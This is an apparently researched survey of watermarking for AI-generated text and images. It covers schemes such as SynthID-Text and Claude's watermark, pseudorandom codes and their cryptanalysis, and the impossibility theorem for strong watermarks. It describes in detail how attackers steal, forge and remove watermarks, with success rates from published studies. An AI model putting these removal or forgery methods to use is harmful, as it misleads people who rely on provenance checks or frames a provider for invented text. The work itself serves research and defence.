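In *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026), Milis, Sander and colleagues measured how much detection rates vary between models. They applied TextSeal to several open models, set the false positive rate at one in a thousand and ran the detector on the first 100 tokens of each answer. At the same sampling setting, the detector flagged 96% of the answers from SmolLM2-1.7B, a small model that often has several plausible next tokens, and 6% of those from Google's more predictable Gemma-3-4B. It flagged 58% of the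 answers from Qwen2.5-7B, and 98% when run on the complete answers, which averaged about 360 tokens.

In an update to *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), OpenAI announced on 5 October that it was extending its marking to text in the EU. Its method, textGrain, limits how much of the model's randomness the key replaces, so that answers to the same prompt still vary. In *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026) proved that this limit makes the mark harder to detect in predictable text. They considered texts of n tokens and let the model's uncertainty about each next token shrink as n grows. In unedited text, the Gumbel mark remains detectable as long as this uncertainty shrinks more slowly than 1/n, while the basic form of textGrain requires it to shrink more slowly than 1/√n, a much stricter condition.

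The loss comes from OpenAI's particular construction, because Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee built another scheme that keeps as much randomness as textGrain and remains detectable where textGrain does not. They also developed a more efficient detector. Their results appeared in the same month as OpenAI's announcement, whereas the secret design of CSS had prevented such prompt outside review.

### The watermark in Claude

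On 14 August 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* announced that future Claude models would watermark their text to comply with the EU's AI Act. The company said it uses a version of SynthID-Text with its own key. The watermark carries no information about the user. Anthropic applies it worldwide because the company has no durable way to restrict the watermark to one region.

By early December 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 supported models, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2. All of them mark text in Anthropic's own products, and nearly all also mark it when customers use them through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. For six of the older models, the mark may be unreliable if a customer changes the default sampling settings.

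Detection is in private preview. Regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups can apply for access, as can some companies that have to check their own Claude output. Anthropic plans to widen access. It already offers a free public checker for files that Claude produces, but those files carry a signed label in their metadata, which anyone can check without a secret key.

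Anthropic is cautious about positive results because Claude may have written the text, or may have translated or heavily edited somebody else's. A negative result proves even less, especially for a short text. Code and factual passages carry less of the mark than other writing. If Claude corrects only the grammar of an essay, it may change too few words for the mark to be detectable.

A company can name its watermarking method without publishing every detail. Anthropic says that the key works together with "a few words that come before", but does not say how many, and Carmona and colleagues note that the exact versions used by Anthropic and OpenAI are not public. This secrecy adds very little security. If there were four equally likely numbers of preceding words, hiding the right one would add the equivalent of two bits to the key, by Shannon's measure. Carmona and colleagues also cite research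 in which a few queries to a model were enough to identify an undisclosed scheme.

### Learning a watermark from its output

An attacker without the key can still study its effects by comparing marked text with ordinary text. If "overcast" follows "cold and" much more often in marked text, the key probably makes that word more likely there. Once the attacker has learned enough of these biases, they can use another model to write text that has them.

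Nikola Jovanović, Robin Staab and Martin Vechev made this a practical attack in 2024, calling it watermark stealing. Pang repeated it that year on a green-list watermark in Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta. The attack required 2.2 million tokens of marked output, or about 11,000 answers of 200 tokens each, and 91% of the forgeries succeeded. It used neither a leaked key nor a detector, so any deployed system must expect attacks under these conditions.

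This attack gets much harder with each token added to the context, because longer contexts repeat far less often and an attacker who sees a context only once learns almost nothing from it. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion pairs and 125 trillion triples, though ordinary language uses only a tiny fraction of them. Milis and colleagues reported in October 2026 that this kind of learned forgery worked against TextSeal on most texts when the context was two tokens long, but at most 3% of the time when it was three tokens long.

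A 3% success rate could still be thirty times the false positive rate in those tests, so a three-token context may not stop the leak entirely. The result also comes from one watermark and a limited collection of text, but it suggests that the 2024 attack succeeded in large part because the contexts were short. SynthID-Text should be harder to learn than the version of TextSeal that resisted, because Dathathri and colleagues used a four-token context.

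Pang also described a kind of forgery that requires no learning. The forger changes a few words of a genuine watermarked text to make it false, for example by moving Alan Turing's birth from 1912 to 1950. In Pang's tests, 94% of the texts altered in this way were still detected as watermarked. Of 100 that Pang checked by hand, 92 were fluent and wrong. In the green-list example, with a context of one token, changing three tokens can remove at most six green ones. That leaves at least 84 of the original 90, for a z-score of at least about 5.6. The provider cannot easily prevent this, because the same tolerance for changes lets the mark survive honest editing. A secret key therefore offers little protection against this kind of forgery.

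### What knowing the design adds

In November 2026, Carmona and colleagues tested whether a public description of a watermark helps an attacker. They assumed an attacker who knows everything about the watermark except the key and can collect marked text, but has no access to the detector. This attacker can tell from the description whether the watermark is easier to forge or to remove, and choose the easier attack.

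They tried up to three forgery methods on each watermark, using between 200 and 12,000 marked texts, and set every detector to a 5% false positive rate. For removal, they measured how much of the detector's ability to tell marked from ordinary text disappeared under the most damaging edit. The table gives their results for the model OPT-1.3B.

| Watermark | What determines the keyed choice | Forgeries accepted | Detection ability lost |
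|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed green list (Unigram) | The key alone | 100% | 15% |
| Green list, short context | The previous token | 94% | 37% |
| Green list, longer context | Several previous tokens | 5% | 93% |
| SynthID-Text | Several previous tokens | 6% | 66% |
| KeyedLex | The grammar of the previous sentence | 33% | 53% |

Forgers succeeded against SynthID-Text no more often than expected from the false positive rate on one model, and 9% of the time on a second, Mistral-7B. Rewording the text reduced the watermark's detectability by about two thirds on both models. Watermarks that used fixed lists or one-token contexts were easier to forge but more resistant to rewording.

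Carmona and colleagues conclude that every existing watermark they compared fails, because an attacker will choose whichever of forgery or removal the watermark resists less. This is a fair practical warning, although their ranking compares the share of forgeries accepted with the share of detection ability lost, which are different quantities. It is weaker evidence that publishing the design does harm, because an attacker who knew nothing about the design could try both attacks and keep whichever worked. Publishing the design saves that attacker some effort but does not create the weakness.

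Carmona and colleagues' KeyedLex watermark allows a more direct test. It is a green-list watermark whose list changes once per sentence. A program labels the words of each sentence by class, such as noun or verb, and calculates the share of each class. In "The cat sat on the mat", nouns and determiners make up a third each, and the verb and the preposition a sixth each. The system sorts sentences into four groups by these shares, and each sentence's group determines the green list for the next sentence. Since a paraphrase changes words more often than grammar, the group tends to survive rewording. The detector also tries all four lists on every sentence, so it can often find the mark even when an edit has changed the group. The labelling program and the groups are public, and only the contents of the four lists are secret.

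Forgers succeeded 30% of the time when they had to guess how KeyedLex groups sentences, and 33% when they were given the actual grouping. Publishing that part of the method therefore helped them only slightly, as Kerckhoffs's principle requires. The watermark is not especially secure in other respects. On Mistral-7B, forgers who trained a copy of the model on 10,000 marked texts succeeded 56% of the time. On OPT-1.3B, at a false positive rate of 1%, the detector recognised only 87.5% of unaltered KeyedLex text, compared with all of the SynthID-Text samples.

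Publishing a method can also expose a flaw in its design. In a 2026 theoretical analysis, *Google's LLM Watermarking System is Vulnerable to Layer Inflation Attack*, Omidi, Dong and Wang found a weakness in SynthID-Text's average score that lets an attacker without the key defeat detection.

### Choosing among several keys at random

A provider can make its watermark harder to learn by using more than one key. The attacker then collects texts with different preferences, which partly cancel out. When Pang repeated the stealing attack against a model that used three keys, the success rate fell from 91% to 13%, and with more than seven keys it was close to zero.

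The same cancellation helps attackers remove the watermark. The average of marked output over many keys approaches the model's unwatermarked output, so an attacker who can estimate that average can write text with almost no watermark. Pang's removal attack succeeded over 97% of the time with more than seven keys. Pang found no easy compromise and recommended that providers also limit queries and verify users' identities.

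Toluwani Aremu and colleagues proposed in 2025 to use the mixture as evidence of forgery. As Milis and colleagues summarise the scheme, the provider switches keys at random so that a genuine text matches only one of them. A forger who has learned from many marked texts has picked up the patterns of several keys, so the forged text tends to match more than one. The detector can then treat a text that matches exactly one key as genuine and a text that matches several as suspicious.

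Testing more keys gives an unmarked text more chances to match one by accident. With ten keys, the false positive rate can be up to ten times as high unless the provider raises the threshold, and a higher threshold makes the watermark harder to detect in short texts. The defence also fails against a forger who has the keys and can write a text that matches only one.

### What the key would give a forger

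If a provider publishes only the method, a forger who wants to put Claude's mark on an invented text has to learn the mark from Claude's output. In current experiments, such attempts succeeded less than 10% of the time when the context had three or more tokens. On that evidence, SynthID-Text satisfies Kerckhoffs's principle for forgery of whole texts. But Carmona and colleagues' largest collection held about 12,000 texts, and a popular model produces far more than that every day. Removing the mark is much easier, but rewording a text requires no knowledge of the method, so most of that weakness would remain even if the provider kept the method secret.

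If the key were published, a forger would not need to learn anything. The rules for picking tokens work with any language model, so the forger could run SynthID-Text with Claude's key on a freely available model and have it write whatever they wanted to blame on Claude. The detector tests only whether the text agrees with the key, and this text would agree in the same way as Claude's own.

In the experiments on KeyedLex, a forger who knew the grouping of sentences succeeded 33% of the time, and one who also had the secret lists succeeded 56% of the time. A forger with the key can do better than 56% by running the detector privately and releasing only the texts that pass. Milis and colleagues, who also tested attackers with access to a detector, ruled out releasing a fully transparent detector for this kind of watermark.

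Once the key was public, anyone could use it to watermark text, so Anthropic could no longer rely on a positive result to identify Claude's writing. A person who had used Claude could also claim that the text was a forgery.

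## Pseudorandom codes: a watermark proved undetectable without the key

The evidence that forgers cannot learn SynthID-Text from its output comes from experiments, so an attacker with more text or a better method might still succeed. Cryptographers prefer a proof that anyone who breaks a system could also solve a mathematical problem they assume is too hard to solve. Since 2023 they have designed watermarks with such proofs, and the most robust of these use pseudorandom codes. The codewords look like random bits to anyone without the key, but the key holder can recognise them even after someone changes some of the bits.

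### Undetectability, soundness and robustness

Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023), in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, defined undetectability by means of a test. A program D sends prompts to two models and may choose each prompt after reading the earlier answers. One model is the original. The other is either a second copy of the original or the watermarked version, and D outputs 1 if it concludes that this model is watermarked. The watermark is undetectable if every efficient D satisfies

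|P(D outputs 1 when the model is watermarked) − P(D outputs 1 when it is the original)| ≤ negl(λ).

Here λ is the security parameter, which sets the length of the key, and negl(λ) shrinks faster than 1 divided by any fixed power of λ. D is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of λ. The definition includes Kerckhoffs's assumption, since only the key is secret from D. It also rules out any loss of quality that an efficient test could detect, because such a test would reveal the watermark.

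A watermark is sound if the detector has only a negligible chance of flagging any text written without knowledge of the key. The detector must also recognise the model's own answers, but only those in which the model made enough random choices. Christ, Gunn and Zamir measure this randomness by empirical entropy, which is −log₂ of the probability that the model gives that answer. An answer that took 100 choices between two equally likely words has 100 bits. If the model has only one possible answer to a prompt, that answer has 0 bits, and any mark would visibly change it.

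The Gumbel method does not pass this test. Christ, Gunn and Zamir understood Scott Aaronson's project to hide the mark only as long as no two answers share a run of words of a certain length. Their own scheme avoids such repeats. The model writes the opening of each answer with ordinary randomness and tracks its entropy. Once the entropy reaches about λ bits, the opening is almost certainly unique, and the system uses it as the context for the rest of the answer. The proof needs only one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse and underlie most of cryptography.

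However, an editor who changes a word of the opening also changes the context for everything after it. In *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, Christ and Gunn (2024) quantify the trade-off between short and long contexts. If the context has ℓ random bits, contexts start to repeat after roughly 2^(ℓ/2) outputs, and the mark survives only if far fewer than one bit in ℓ changes. Increasing the context from 20 bits to 80 delays repeats from about a thousand outputs to about a trillion, but the mark then tolerates changes to far fewer than one bit in 80.

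Christ and Gunn wanted a watermark that was both undetectable and robust. They defined a watermark as robust if the detector still recognises a marked output, except with negligible probability, after errors of a specified kind, such as changes to at most a fixed share of its bits.

### A code with hidden parity checks

An error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that a reader can recover it from a damaged copy. The simplest code repeats each bit, so that 010 becomes 000111000. Anyone can see this pattern, so the code is useless for an undetectable watermark. Christ and Gunn instead hide the redundancy in parity checks, each of which is a short list of positions whose bits must add up to an even number.

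Suppose codewords have eight bits and the secret key consists of four checks. Of the 256 possible strings, 16 satisfy all four checks. The encoder picks one of these at random, for example 10110011. The table also shows what happens if the fourth bit changes, giving 10100011.

| Positions in the check | Bits in 10110011 | Bits in 10100011 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 6 | 1, 1, 0 (even) | 1, 0, 0 (odd) |
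| 2, 3, 8 | 0, 1, 1 (even) | 0, 1, 1 (even) |
| 1, 5, 7 | 1, 0, 1 (even) | 1, 0, 1 (even) |
| 3, 6, 7 | 1, 0, 1 (even) | 1, 0, 1 (even) |

The detector counts how many checks a string satisfies. A random string satisfies each one with probability one half. Four checks are too few for a reliable decision, because 31% of random strings satisfy at least three of them. Out of 10,000 checks, a random string would satisfy about 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50, so a string that satisfied 5,500 would almost certainly be marked.

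The encoder also flips some bits of every codeword at random. Without this noise, anyone could work out the checks from enough codewords by ordinary linear algebra. If each bit is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, a check on t positions still holds with probability

(1 + (1 − 2p)^t) / 2.

| Share of wrong bits | Checks on 3 positions that hold | Checks on 7 positions that hold |
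|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 60.5% |
| 20% | 60.8% | 51.4% |
| 30% | 53.2% | 50.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

Checks on fewer positions survive errors better but are easier to find by brute force. A codeword of 16,384 bits has about 730 billion possible checks on three positions and about 6 × 10²⁵ on seven. Christ and Gunn let the number of positions per check grow with the logarithm of the codeword's length, the fastest growth that still lets the code tolerate a constant share of errors.

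### Replacing the model's randomness

To watermark text, the system treats each token as a string of bits and chooses the bits using a codeword instead of the usual random numbers. Suppose the model gives the next bit a 0.3 probability of being 1. The system writes a 1 with probability 0.6 if the codeword bit is 1, and always writes a 0 if the codeword bit is 0. Codeword bits look like fair coin tosses, so the overall probability of a 1 is still 0.3.

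In general, when the model's probability q of a 1 is at most one half, the system writes a 1 with probability 2q if the codeword bit is 1, and never if it is 0. The text bit agrees with the codeword bit with probability 0.5 + q. That is 80% in the example, 100% when the model has no preference, and only 51% when q is 0.01. For larger values of q, the same rule applies with the roles of 0 and 1 swapped.

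Suppose the codeword is 10110011 and the model is equally likely to output 0 or 1 for every bit except the fourth, which has to be 0. The text becomes 10100011, and three of the four checks hold. Predictable text therefore introduces errors into the codeword, as editing does, and both kinds of error count toward the same limit on how many the code can tolerate. The detector reads the bits of the text and counts how many checks hold.

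Every answer gets a fresh codeword that satisfies the same secret checks, so the answers do not start to resemble one another. To prove undetectability, suppose that a program could tell the watermarked model from the original. Someone could then use a supply of strings as the original model's randomness and run the program on the answers. The answers would come from the original model if the strings were random and from the watermarked model if they were codewords. The program would therefore also tell codewords from random strings, which the assumptions behind the code rule out.

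### The assumptions and the two kinds of key

Christ and Gunn compute a codeword as

x = Gs ⊕ e ⊕ z,

where ⊕ adds strings bit by bit without carrying. G is a matrix whose columns satisfy all the secret checks, s is a fresh random string, e is the noise and z is a fixed random string. The learning parity with noise (LPN) assumption is that, for a random G, no efficient program can tell Gs ⊕ e from random bits, even if it knows G.

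But this G is built around hidden checks, so Christ and Gunn add a second assumption, planted XOR, that nobody can efficiently notice such a check in an otherwise random collection of strings. They can drop planted XOR by making s shorter, which makes G almost perfectly random. They then need a stronger version of LPN, in which the problem stays hard for attackers with running times up to about 2^√n. Their proof holds if either set of assumptions is true.

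The first version of Christ and Gunn's paper used the planted XOR assumption with parameters for which other researchers had shown it to be false. An anonymous conference reviewer noticed this, and Christ and Gunn changed the parameters without losing any of their results.

In the secret-key version of a pseudorandom code, the same key creates and detects codewords. In the public-key version, anyone with G and z can create codewords, but detecting them takes the secret checks. The term "public-key" is easy to misread, because with a publicly detectable watermark anyone can detect the mark, but creating it takes a secret key.

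| Type | Who can embed the mark | Who can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Secret-key code | The key holder | The key holder |
| Public-key code | Anyone | The holder of the secret key |
| Publicly detectable watermark | The holder of the private key | Anyone |

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, suggest public-key codes for a regulator that wants everyone to be able to mark content but only itself to be able to detect the marks. A provider that wants to prevent forgery would have to keep the embedding key secret, since anyone who had it could forge the watermark.

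The code provably withstands changes to any fixed share of its bits below one half. For watermarked text, Christ and Gunn prove that the mark survives random substitutions and, if the text is varied enough, random deletions. A real editor, however, may choose changes after studying other marked texts. *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (Alrabiah, Ananth and colleagues, 2024) proves that the codes also withstand errors that depend on codewords the attacker has already seen. It also shows how to convert the codes so that they stay secure when an attacker can query both the encoder and the decoder. Query access was enough to break the basic spread-spectrum watermark.

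### The version for images

Pseudorandom codes suit image generators better than text generators, because an image generator starts from a large block of random numbers. In *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models*, Gunn, Zhao and Song (2024) applied them to Stable Diffusion 2.1, an open model that turns 16,384 random numbers into a picture. The numbers follow a bell curve centred on zero, so each is equally likely to be positive or negative. The watermark sets the signs to match a codeword and leaves the sizes random. To check a picture, the detector runs the generation process approximately in reverse, reads the signs and tests them against the code's parity checks.

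Gunn and colleagues measured quality by the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares a set of images with a reference set and is lower when the two are more alike. Images generated from a collection of users' prompts scored 63.5 without the watermark and 63.7 with it, a difference within the margin of error. Images marked with Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading, two other watermarks that change the starting noise, scored 68.7 and 69.9.

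They also trained a neural network to detect the mark, using 7,500 marked and 7,500 unmarked images. On new images it was right half the time, no better than guessing. The same network learned to recognise every other watermark they tested.

With a false positive rate of 1%, the detector recognised all unedited marked images. Gunn and colleagues tried ten kinds of removal attack, and none brought detection below 99% while keeping the distance score under 70. Heavy JPEG compression reduced detection to 94% but left the pictures visibly blurred. Their forgery tests were more limited. An attack that raised the false positive rates of Tree-Ring and an older watermark, StegaStamp, had no effect on the rate for their own watermark.

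Most watermark developers estimate the false positive rate from samples. Gunn and colleagues instead proved an upper limit on that rate. The provider chooses the limit when it creates the key, and the limit holds for any image made without knowledge of the key.

The proof of undetectability does not cover the version the researchers tested. In most experiments, they used checks that each covered only three positions, because this made the watermark more robust. They acknowledged that a determined attacker could detect it without the key in a number of steps proportional to 16,384², or about 270 million. Checks on seven positions would have been more secure, but the detector worked with them only on unaltered images. The researchers warned against using the scheme where undetectability is critical.

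### What cryptanalysts found

A security proof of this kind shows how the attacker's work grows as the codewords get longer, but not how much work an attack takes at the length a real system uses. Wang and colleagues calculated this for the text and image versions, assuming an attacker who knows the public embedding key. Cryptographers commonly aim for systems that take at least 2¹²⁸ operations to break.

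In the easiest case, an attacker could detect the mark with about 2²² (four million) operations. For the image version, detection took fewer than 2⁴⁶ operations at every check size from three to seven positions. Removal took more operations, but still fewer than 2⁷⁵ for text and 2⁶⁰ for images. Part of the weakness came from how the implementations generate keys. With three-position checks, nearly every key had a flaw that made the mark easier to detect.

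Wang and colleagues confirmed the attacks on Stable Diffusion with 128 keys. With three-position checks, one attack always recovered enough of the secret key to recognise 93% of marked images without flagging any unmarked ones. In a test on 100 images, the attack removed the watermark from 67% when each pixel could change by at most about 3% of its range, and from 96% when the limit was about 6%.

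The results do not refute LPN or planted XOR. They also assume that the attacker has the embedding key, which Gunn and colleagues' software stores with the secret checks. But keeping the embedding key secret would not protect the three-position version. Christ, Golowich and colleagues, who include both inventors of the codes, note in *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (2025) that an attacker could recover that version's detection key by testing about 4.4 trillion (16,384³) possible checks against marked images. They accept that motivated attackers can often learn the detection key at practical settings.

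Wang and colleagues suggested larger parameters and a better way to generate keys, which makes flawed keys very unlikely. For removing the watermark to take 2¹²⁸ operations, a codeword would need more than 2²⁴ bits (about 17 million). They estimated that the longest answers from the language models they considered could hold about a million bits, and an image from the generators could hold 65,536.

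They also found the text version impractical even without an attacker. They built it into a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and at normal sampling settings the detector could not find the mark in answers of 1,024 tokens. When they increased the randomness until the detector found the mark in 60% of answers, the text frequently mixed languages and was hard to read. The model needs 18 bits to represent each token, while realistic text contains only about one bit of entropy per word, according to Christ, Golowich and colleagues. Most of the bits are therefore nearly predetermined and carry little of the codeword.

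### Newer codes

All the codes proposed before December 2025 depend on a small hidden structure, such as a short parity check, that an attacker can search for. The search time grows faster than any fixed power of the codeword's length, but not much faster. Christ, Golowich and colleagues built a code without this weakness. They take a standard error-correcting code, secretly shuffle the positions and relabel the symbols at each position, and add noise. The work required for the best attack may grow exponentially with the code's length, though with a smaller exponent than trying every key.

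The code tolerates insertions and deletions as well as substitutions, wherever the editor chooses to make them. The proof covers a smaller share of edits in more predictable text, and halving the entropy per token reduces that share by a factor of roughly 128.

Its security depends on a new assumption, the permuted codes conjecture, which has had less scrutiny than LPN. Christ, Golowich and colleagues showed that it follows from a conjecture that other cryptographers had already used for private database searches. They also showed that leaving out the shuffling, the relabelling or the noise makes the conjecture false in general.

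They do not know how to give their code a public embedding key. *High-Rate Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes for Edit Errors* (2026) gives a general method for building public-key codes that tolerate insertions and deletions. Other cryptographers are looking for alternatives to the original assumptions. *Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes from Distorted McEliece Assumptions* (Dyseryn, Francati and Venturi, 2026) uses variants of the assumptions behind McEliece, a public-key encryption system from 1978. *Advancing Pseudorandom Codes* (Chen, Mao and Yi, 2026) studies codes without parity checks and security against active attackers.

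### What happens if the provider publishes the detector

Pseudorandom codes satisfy Kerckhoffs's principle in its textbook sense, with a public method and a secret key, if the parameters are large enough and the assumptions hold. An attacker who knows the whole design and collects any feasible amount of output finds no pattern to learn, and the attacks that learned green lists from marked text need one. The three-position image version does not meet this standard, because an attacker can find its key.

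The proof does not guarantee that the mark survives unlimited editing. *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (2025) notes that the image watermark is lost once half of the recovered bits are wrong. Christ, Gunn and Zamir proved that someone with a strong form of query access to the model can remove any undetectable text watermark.

The proof of undetectability also does not apply once the detector is public, because the detector contains the secret checks. Publishing the detector would allow forgery, as with other secret-key watermarks, but it would not make the model's output worse. Gunn and colleagues suggested giving the detection key only to large platforms such as Meta and X. In their implementation, that key also embeds the mark, so any platform that received it could forge the provider's watermark.

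The code by Christ, Golowich and colleagues solves part of this problem. Its robustness proof holds even against an attacker who has the detection key and unlimited computing power but stays within the edit limit. A provider could therefore publish the detector without making the mark easier to remove by edits within that limit. To prevent forgery as well, the provider would have to add something that others cannot produce with the published key, such as the digital signature that Christ and Gunn combined with their codes in 2024.

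## Removing a watermark without knowing the scheme

The robustness proofs for pseudorandom codes cover edits up to a fixed limit, such as changes to a certain share of the bits. An attacker can exceed that limit as long as the altered text or image still serves their purpose. In 2023, researchers from Harvard and other universities proved that, under two assumptions, such an attacker can remove any watermark without knowing its key or method. Later experiments removed many image watermarks under similar conditions, but the evidence on text is more mixed.

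### The impossibility theorem

In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) distinguish weak watermarks, which only have to survive a specified set of changes, from strong ones, which no attacker with limited computing power can remove without making the content significantly worse. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible under their assumptions. Pseudorandom codes do not contradict this result because they only guarantee weak watermarking.

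The theorem allows the attacker to change the meaning of a text as well as its wording. In a talk on the result, *The Impossibility of (Strong) Watermarking*, Barak (2023) gives the example of a student who asks ChatGPT for an essay but will accept any other essay that would get an A.

Zhang and colleagues measure the quality of an answer y to a prompt x with a function Q(x, y) between 0 and 1. They assume the attacker can compute Q at least well enough to tell whether a changed answer is as good as the original. They also assume the attacker can make small random changes, each with some minimum chance of preserving quality, and that a series of such changes can lead from any good answer to any other without passing through a bad one.

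The attacker starts with the marked answer and keeps making changes, discarding any that lower the quality. This is a random walk through the set of good answers. After enough steps, the current answer no longer depends on the marked one.

Suppose a prompt has a million good answers and the provider's key marks 10,000 of them, or 1%. If the walk is equally likely to end at any of the million, it has a 99% chance of ending at an unmarked one. Another key would mark a different 10,000, but the chance would still be 99%. The provider could mark more answers, but people might write those answers themselves, so the false positive rate would rise.

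In the general case, Zhang and colleagues show that the attacker succeeds with a probability of about

(1 − ε) / 2,

where ε is the false positive rate. The number of changes the attacker has to try is proportional to t / p. Here p is the chance that a change preserves quality, and t is the mixing time, which is the number of steps the walk needs to lose track of its starting point. With a false positive rate of 10%, the attacker succeeds 45% of the time. The formula divides by two because this version of the theorem requires the assumptions to hold only for answers of at least median quality. If they hold for nearly all answers, the probability approaches 1 − ε, or 90%.

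A better key does not help the provider, because the provider picks the key independently of the attacker's changes and the key cannot influence where the walk ends. Keeping the design more secret does not help either, because the attacker never uses the design or the detector. The theorem therefore applies to both secret-key and publicly detectable watermarks.

The assumptions fail when a prompt has only one good answer, but the provider cannot watermark such an answer either. Zhang and colleagues conclude that their assumption about small changes should hold wherever watermarking is possible. This does not quite follow, because watermarking requires many good answers but does not require that small changes connect them. The model can write any of them from scratch.

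*CLUE-MARK* (2024) contains a shorter proof that does not need a random walk. It defines two sets of images as equal in quality if no efficient program without the key can tell them apart. Under that definition, an undetectable watermark leaves marked and unmarked images equal in quality, so a perfectly robust detector would have to treat them alike and could not distinguish them. The proof rules out a watermark that is both undetectable and perfectly robust, but it does not show how an attacker would find the unmarked image or how much work that would take.

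### Judging quality

Zhang and colleagues defend their assumption about quality with the rule of thumb that checking an answer is easier than producing one. The attacker could ask the watermarked model itself to grade the text. Edelman, Zhang and Barak (2023), in *Watermarking in the Sand*, point out that a grade or a yes-or-no answer is too short to carry a watermark. They expect the balance to shift further towards attackers, because better models will judge text better without making watermarks easier to embed.

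The theorem's attack is harder to apply to program code. *Disappearing Ink* (2025) argues that checking a program requires observing how it behaves when it runs, which may take as much computation as writing it. If so, one of the theorem's assumptions fails and its attack might be pointless. Even then, code watermarks that depend on the preceding few tokens are not secure. The same paper reports that obfuscation, which disguises a program's text while preserving its behaviour, defeats them.

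Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption on ordinary prose in *Sandcastles in the Storm*. They changed watermarked answers up to 20 times in succession and had people compare 795 of the resulting texts with the originals. They then tested how well language models predicted the human verdicts. The best judge, a version of GPT-4o trained for the task, scored 77% on a measure that combines both kinds of error. For about a quarter of the texts this judge approved, people preferred the original.

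Rejecting a good change only wastes the attacker's time, but wrongly approved changes can accumulate over a long walk. Models have improved a lot since GPT-4o, so today's judges may make fewer mistakes. Harel-Canada and colleagues acknowledged that better judges could make the attack viable.

### How far small changes can go

The theorem does not give the mixing time, which grows roughly in proportion to 1 / (1 − g), where g is a number between 0 and 1 that is close to 1 when the walk rarely moves from one part of the set to another. If g is 0.99, this factor is 100, and if g is 0.999999, it is a million. Nobody can calculate g for real text because there are too many possible answers.

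Harel-Canada and colleagues suspect that good texts form separate islands, with worse texts between them. For example, *Star Wars* and *The Lord of the Rings* could both answer a request for a story, but changing one into the other in small steps would probably produce an incoherent mixture along the way. A writer can avoid this by starting again, but an attacker who rejects every bad intermediate draft may never reach the second story.

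To test whether a walk of repeated edits erases the traces of its starting text, researchers took two answers to the same prompt and repeatedly changed one of them, using up to 1,000 steps for single words and 100 for whole documents. They then asked a language model which of the two answers the changed text came from. It got 53 of the 4,555 tests wrong, and stronger models identified the correct answer in those cases.

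This is good evidence that the walks did not mix as the theorem requires, but an attacker may not need them to, because a text can lose its watermark while keeping its topic and plot. In the same study, the walks removed the watermark 26% of the time on average, even though every walk's output could still be traced to its starting text.

Harel-Canada and colleagues lowered their estimate of how often watermarks could be removed without loss of quality to 10% after ten volunteers reviewed a sample of the successful texts. The results varied widely. Sentence-by-sentence changes removed one watermark with quality intact 49% of the time, while word-by-word changes never succeeded against another. One method of rewriting whole documents took 213 seconds per step, or almost six hours for 100 steps.

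Zhang and colleagues had reported much better results for the attacker. On three text watermarks applied to Llama-2-7B, they reduced average z-scores from 3.5–8.2 to 0.7–1.6, too low for detection even at a 5% false positive rate. When GPT-4 compared the texts before and after, the average score was about −0.08 on a scale from −1 to 1. But a text lost a point only if GPT-4 strongly preferred the original, so slight damage didn't affect the score. The volunteers in the later study counted any preference for the original as a loss, which probably explains part of the disagreement. Their stricter standard is the better one for a student who needs the same grade.

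An attacker who needs one particular message has less freedom than the student. Someone spreading a false story about a named politician cannot accept an equally well-written story about somebody else. The theorem's measure of quality can include this requirement, but then fewer answers count as good, and it is less certain that a series of small changes can lead from one good answer to another.

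Text watermarks can still fail against other attacks, despite the low success rate of random walks. *Challenging the promise of invisible ink in the era of large models* (2025), an article from MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, describes research by Nils Lukas, Toluwani Aremu and colleagues. They assumed an attacker who knows the public method but has neither the key nor access to the provider's model. For less than $10 of computing, this attacker evaded detection more than 96% of the time on all four watermarks tested, with little effect on quality. Lukas nevertheless considers watermarks "just immature" and compares them to early ciphers.

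### Image watermarks

Images are easier to alter without visible damage. In *UnMarker*, a 2025 paper from the University of Waterloo, Kassis and Hengartner assumed an attacker who has only the marked image, knows nothing about the watermark, and cannot query the detector. The attacker also has no unmarked images from the provider and lacks the resources to train a large model. The researchers tested the attack on seven watermarks from the research literature. The detector for the most resistant watermark still recognised 43% of the images after the attack.

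The University of Waterloo's *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes* reports that UnMarker worked more than half the time on different AI models, including those using Google's SynthID and Meta's Stable Signature. Kassis reported a larger effect for SynthID, with detection falling from 100% to about 21% (United Nations University, *UnMarker*). Kassis also says that the tool takes at most two minutes and that the result is visually identical (paNOW, *Canadian researchers create tool to remove anti-deepfake watermarks from AI content*, 2025), but *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* describes the images as slightly degraded.

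A positive result can be informative even when the detection rate is below 50%, provided the detector rarely flags genuine photographs. United Nations University calls such a rate essentially worthless because it is no better than chance, but that is true only of a detector that also flags half of all genuine photographs. Suppose a detector with a false positive rate of one in a thousand examines 1,000 attacked images and 1,000 genuine ones. At a detection rate of 43%, it flags 430 of the attacked images and about one genuine photograph. It still misses the other 570 attacked images.

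The attacker also cannot tell which images the detector would miss. As *ProxyEraseAgent* (2026) explains, a mild change may leave the watermark intact, while a stronger one may damage the image without weakening the watermark further. If each image independently had a 79% chance of passing as unmarked, all five images in a set would pass only 31% of the time. *Disentangle and Drop* (2026) found that one removal method worked on seven families of watermarks with the same settings. Harsher changes improved removal mainly by damaging the images.

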